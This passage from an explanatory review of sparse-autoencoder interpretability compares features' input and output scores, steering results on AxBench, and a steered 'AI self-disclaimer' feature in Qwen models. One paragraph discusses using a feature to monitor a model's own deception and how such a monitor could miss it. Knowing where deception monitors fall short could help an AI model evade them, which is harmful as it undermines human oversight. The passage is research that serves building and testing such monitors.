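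For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the token in $L$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $P_{\text{normal}}$ is the same quantity without the amplification. The table shows two features from Gemma-2-2B.

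| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate amplification | No visible effect | A fluent sentence about a girl's hair |
| Strong amplification | Mostly repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

In a sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

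A feature with an input score of 0 can still have inputs that are easy to describe. The "hair" feature fires on tokens other than "hair", but it could have a regular trigger, such as words that often come just before "hair". Features with output scores near 0 can also affect what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary", which is why it produced "school". The output score misses this effect because it covers only "primary" and similar tokens. The finding is therefore that features rarely promote the same tokens they fire on, which doesn't show that features with readable inputs have no function.

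The output score is still useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its features. On the steering benchmark AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9 times) in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2 times) in another. The paper's headline figure of two to three times comes from comparing its results with lower scores in an earlier study. The filter also doesn't help with a concept that has only low-scoring features, and the average leaves those features out.

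*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activations best track a behaviour are not always the best for steering it.

### Many mismatches are predictable

*From Input to Output* found that 70.7% of features have different input and output meanings, but the difference is usually small. Of the 215 features in the analysis, 63.7% respond to one concept and promote a related one. For example, a tourism feature promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", and a truck feature promotes "freight" and "loading". A model that predicts the next word should have many features like these, since text about trucks often goes on to mention freight.

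The researchers established a connection between what a feature detects and what it promotes for all but 7% of the features. One of the exceptions responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Even where there is a connection, it can be hard to guess. For example, few people would predict that a feature for the word "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting".

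The percentages also depend on how strictly one compares meanings. A feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a mismatch in this study, but another researcher could reasonably say that it both detects and promotes legal language.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole dictionaries by training 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability with a detection test and steering with AxBench, where a judge rates whether generated text contains the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions.

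They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If you picked two dictionaries at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest among dictionaries with an L0 of about 50 (tau = 0.54). At the two highest levels of L0, it was slightly negative, though not significantly.

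The researchers then kept only features that, when amplified, substantially changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a maximum of 2. The correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best. Their data don't quite show this, because they compared the steering scores of the selected features with the interpretability score of the whole dictionary. The selected features could be more or less interpretable than the rest. The study does show that a dictionary's average interpretability score is a poor basis for choosing which dictionary to steer with.

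### The "AI self-disclaimer" feature

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top-activating examples typically begin with the model saying that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer.

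They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 12 answers to each. They repeated this while adding the feature's direction to the model's activations at several strengths, including negative ones, which push the activations in the opposite direction.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

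At +500, the model replaced many disclaimers with contemplative lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination." Words associated with introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

Most of these answers were not fully coherent. Only 12 of the 96 were lexically intact, meaning no run of five words appeared twice and more than 60% of the words were distinct. Without steering, 89 of 96 were intact. A standard check for very short answers and immediate repetition flagged none of the answers at +500. The push was also large, at about 60% of the typical length of the model's activation vectors during writing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the label fails under strong amplification, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at its natural strengths.

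Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B at a strength of −200 gave much cleaner text, with 88.9% of answers lexically intact. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Since a negative strength pushes against the feature's direction, we would expect fewer disclaimers from the feature's label, but not the use of "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such cases are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no further convincing example, although most of the strong steering in that model damaged the text too much for a fair test. They also took their labels from samples they generated themselves. A search through a large corpus might have found the contemplative text and led to a better label.

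The same study shows why an intervention on one feature can miss its function. Suppressing the disclaimer feature, a philosophy feature or a wonder feature separately left recipes and car instructions intact. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same strength, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholder codes. Suppressing five comparable sets of three other features produced none in 360 answers. Perhaps the model can rely on the remaining features when it loses only one. But suppressing three features also moves the activations nearly twice as far as suppressing one, and this larger change could explain the codes instead. When the researchers suppressed the philosophy feature alone by about the same total amount, 1 of 90 answers had placeholder codes, which is too few cases to separate the two explanations cleanly.

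### When the input description is enough

For some features, we can correctly infer the function from the input. The Arabic-script feature fires selectively on Arabic text and helps the model predict it. *From Input to Output* describes a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks".

What a feature detects is most likely to match what it does when the detected pattern tends to continue. Arabic text is usually followed by more Arabic, and a passage about masonry will probably mention more masonry. A closing bracket is rarely followed by another one, so a bracket feature is more likely to have an effect that differs from its inputs. This is a rough guide to when a description of a feature's inputs also describes its effect, but checking that still requires an intervention.

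For some uses, a feature's effect on the model doesn't matter. If someone wants to find every passage about brain science in a large dataset, a feature that fires on those passages and little else is enough, even if the language model never uses it. The searcher needs good precision and recall on that dataset, and can measure both without intervening on the model. Wang and colleagues likewise name data filtering as a use for feature descriptions, despite their results on steering.

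Using a feature to monitor a model's behaviour may require more evidence than using it to search a dataset. A feature that fires on text about deception would find stories about liars, but this wouldn't show that it fires when the model itself is deceiving someone. Testing that requires examples of the model's own deceptive behaviour. An intervention would be needed only to test whether the feature helps cause the deception.

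### Evidence of monosemanticity and its definition

The word "monosemantic" is ambiguous if different uses need different properties. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, lists five criteria researchers apply: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

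The paper argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Of the other criteria, the paper argues that some are inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity and some make a unit easier for people to understand.

On this view, coherent top examples and high precision would count as evidence. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang treat prediction tests the same way. They subtract an uninformative guess's score from a description's score and treat the difference as evidence about whether a feature is monosemantic, but not as proof.

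The definition would change whether some features count as monosemantic. The Gemma feature that promotes words beginning with R fires on tokens with nothing obvious in common, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs. It could still be monosemantic if its only role is to represent the next word's first letter. A feature that fires on every closing bracket and nothing else would not count as monosemantic if no later layer used it.

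Under the second condition, whether a feature counts as monosemantic depends on the behavior being explained. One feature for all plural nouns may be enough to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "are", because "dogs" and "children" both need "are". Separate features for regular and irregular nouns would help explain how the model spells plurals. The plural feature could therefore count as monosemantic in a study of verb agreement but not in a study of spelling.
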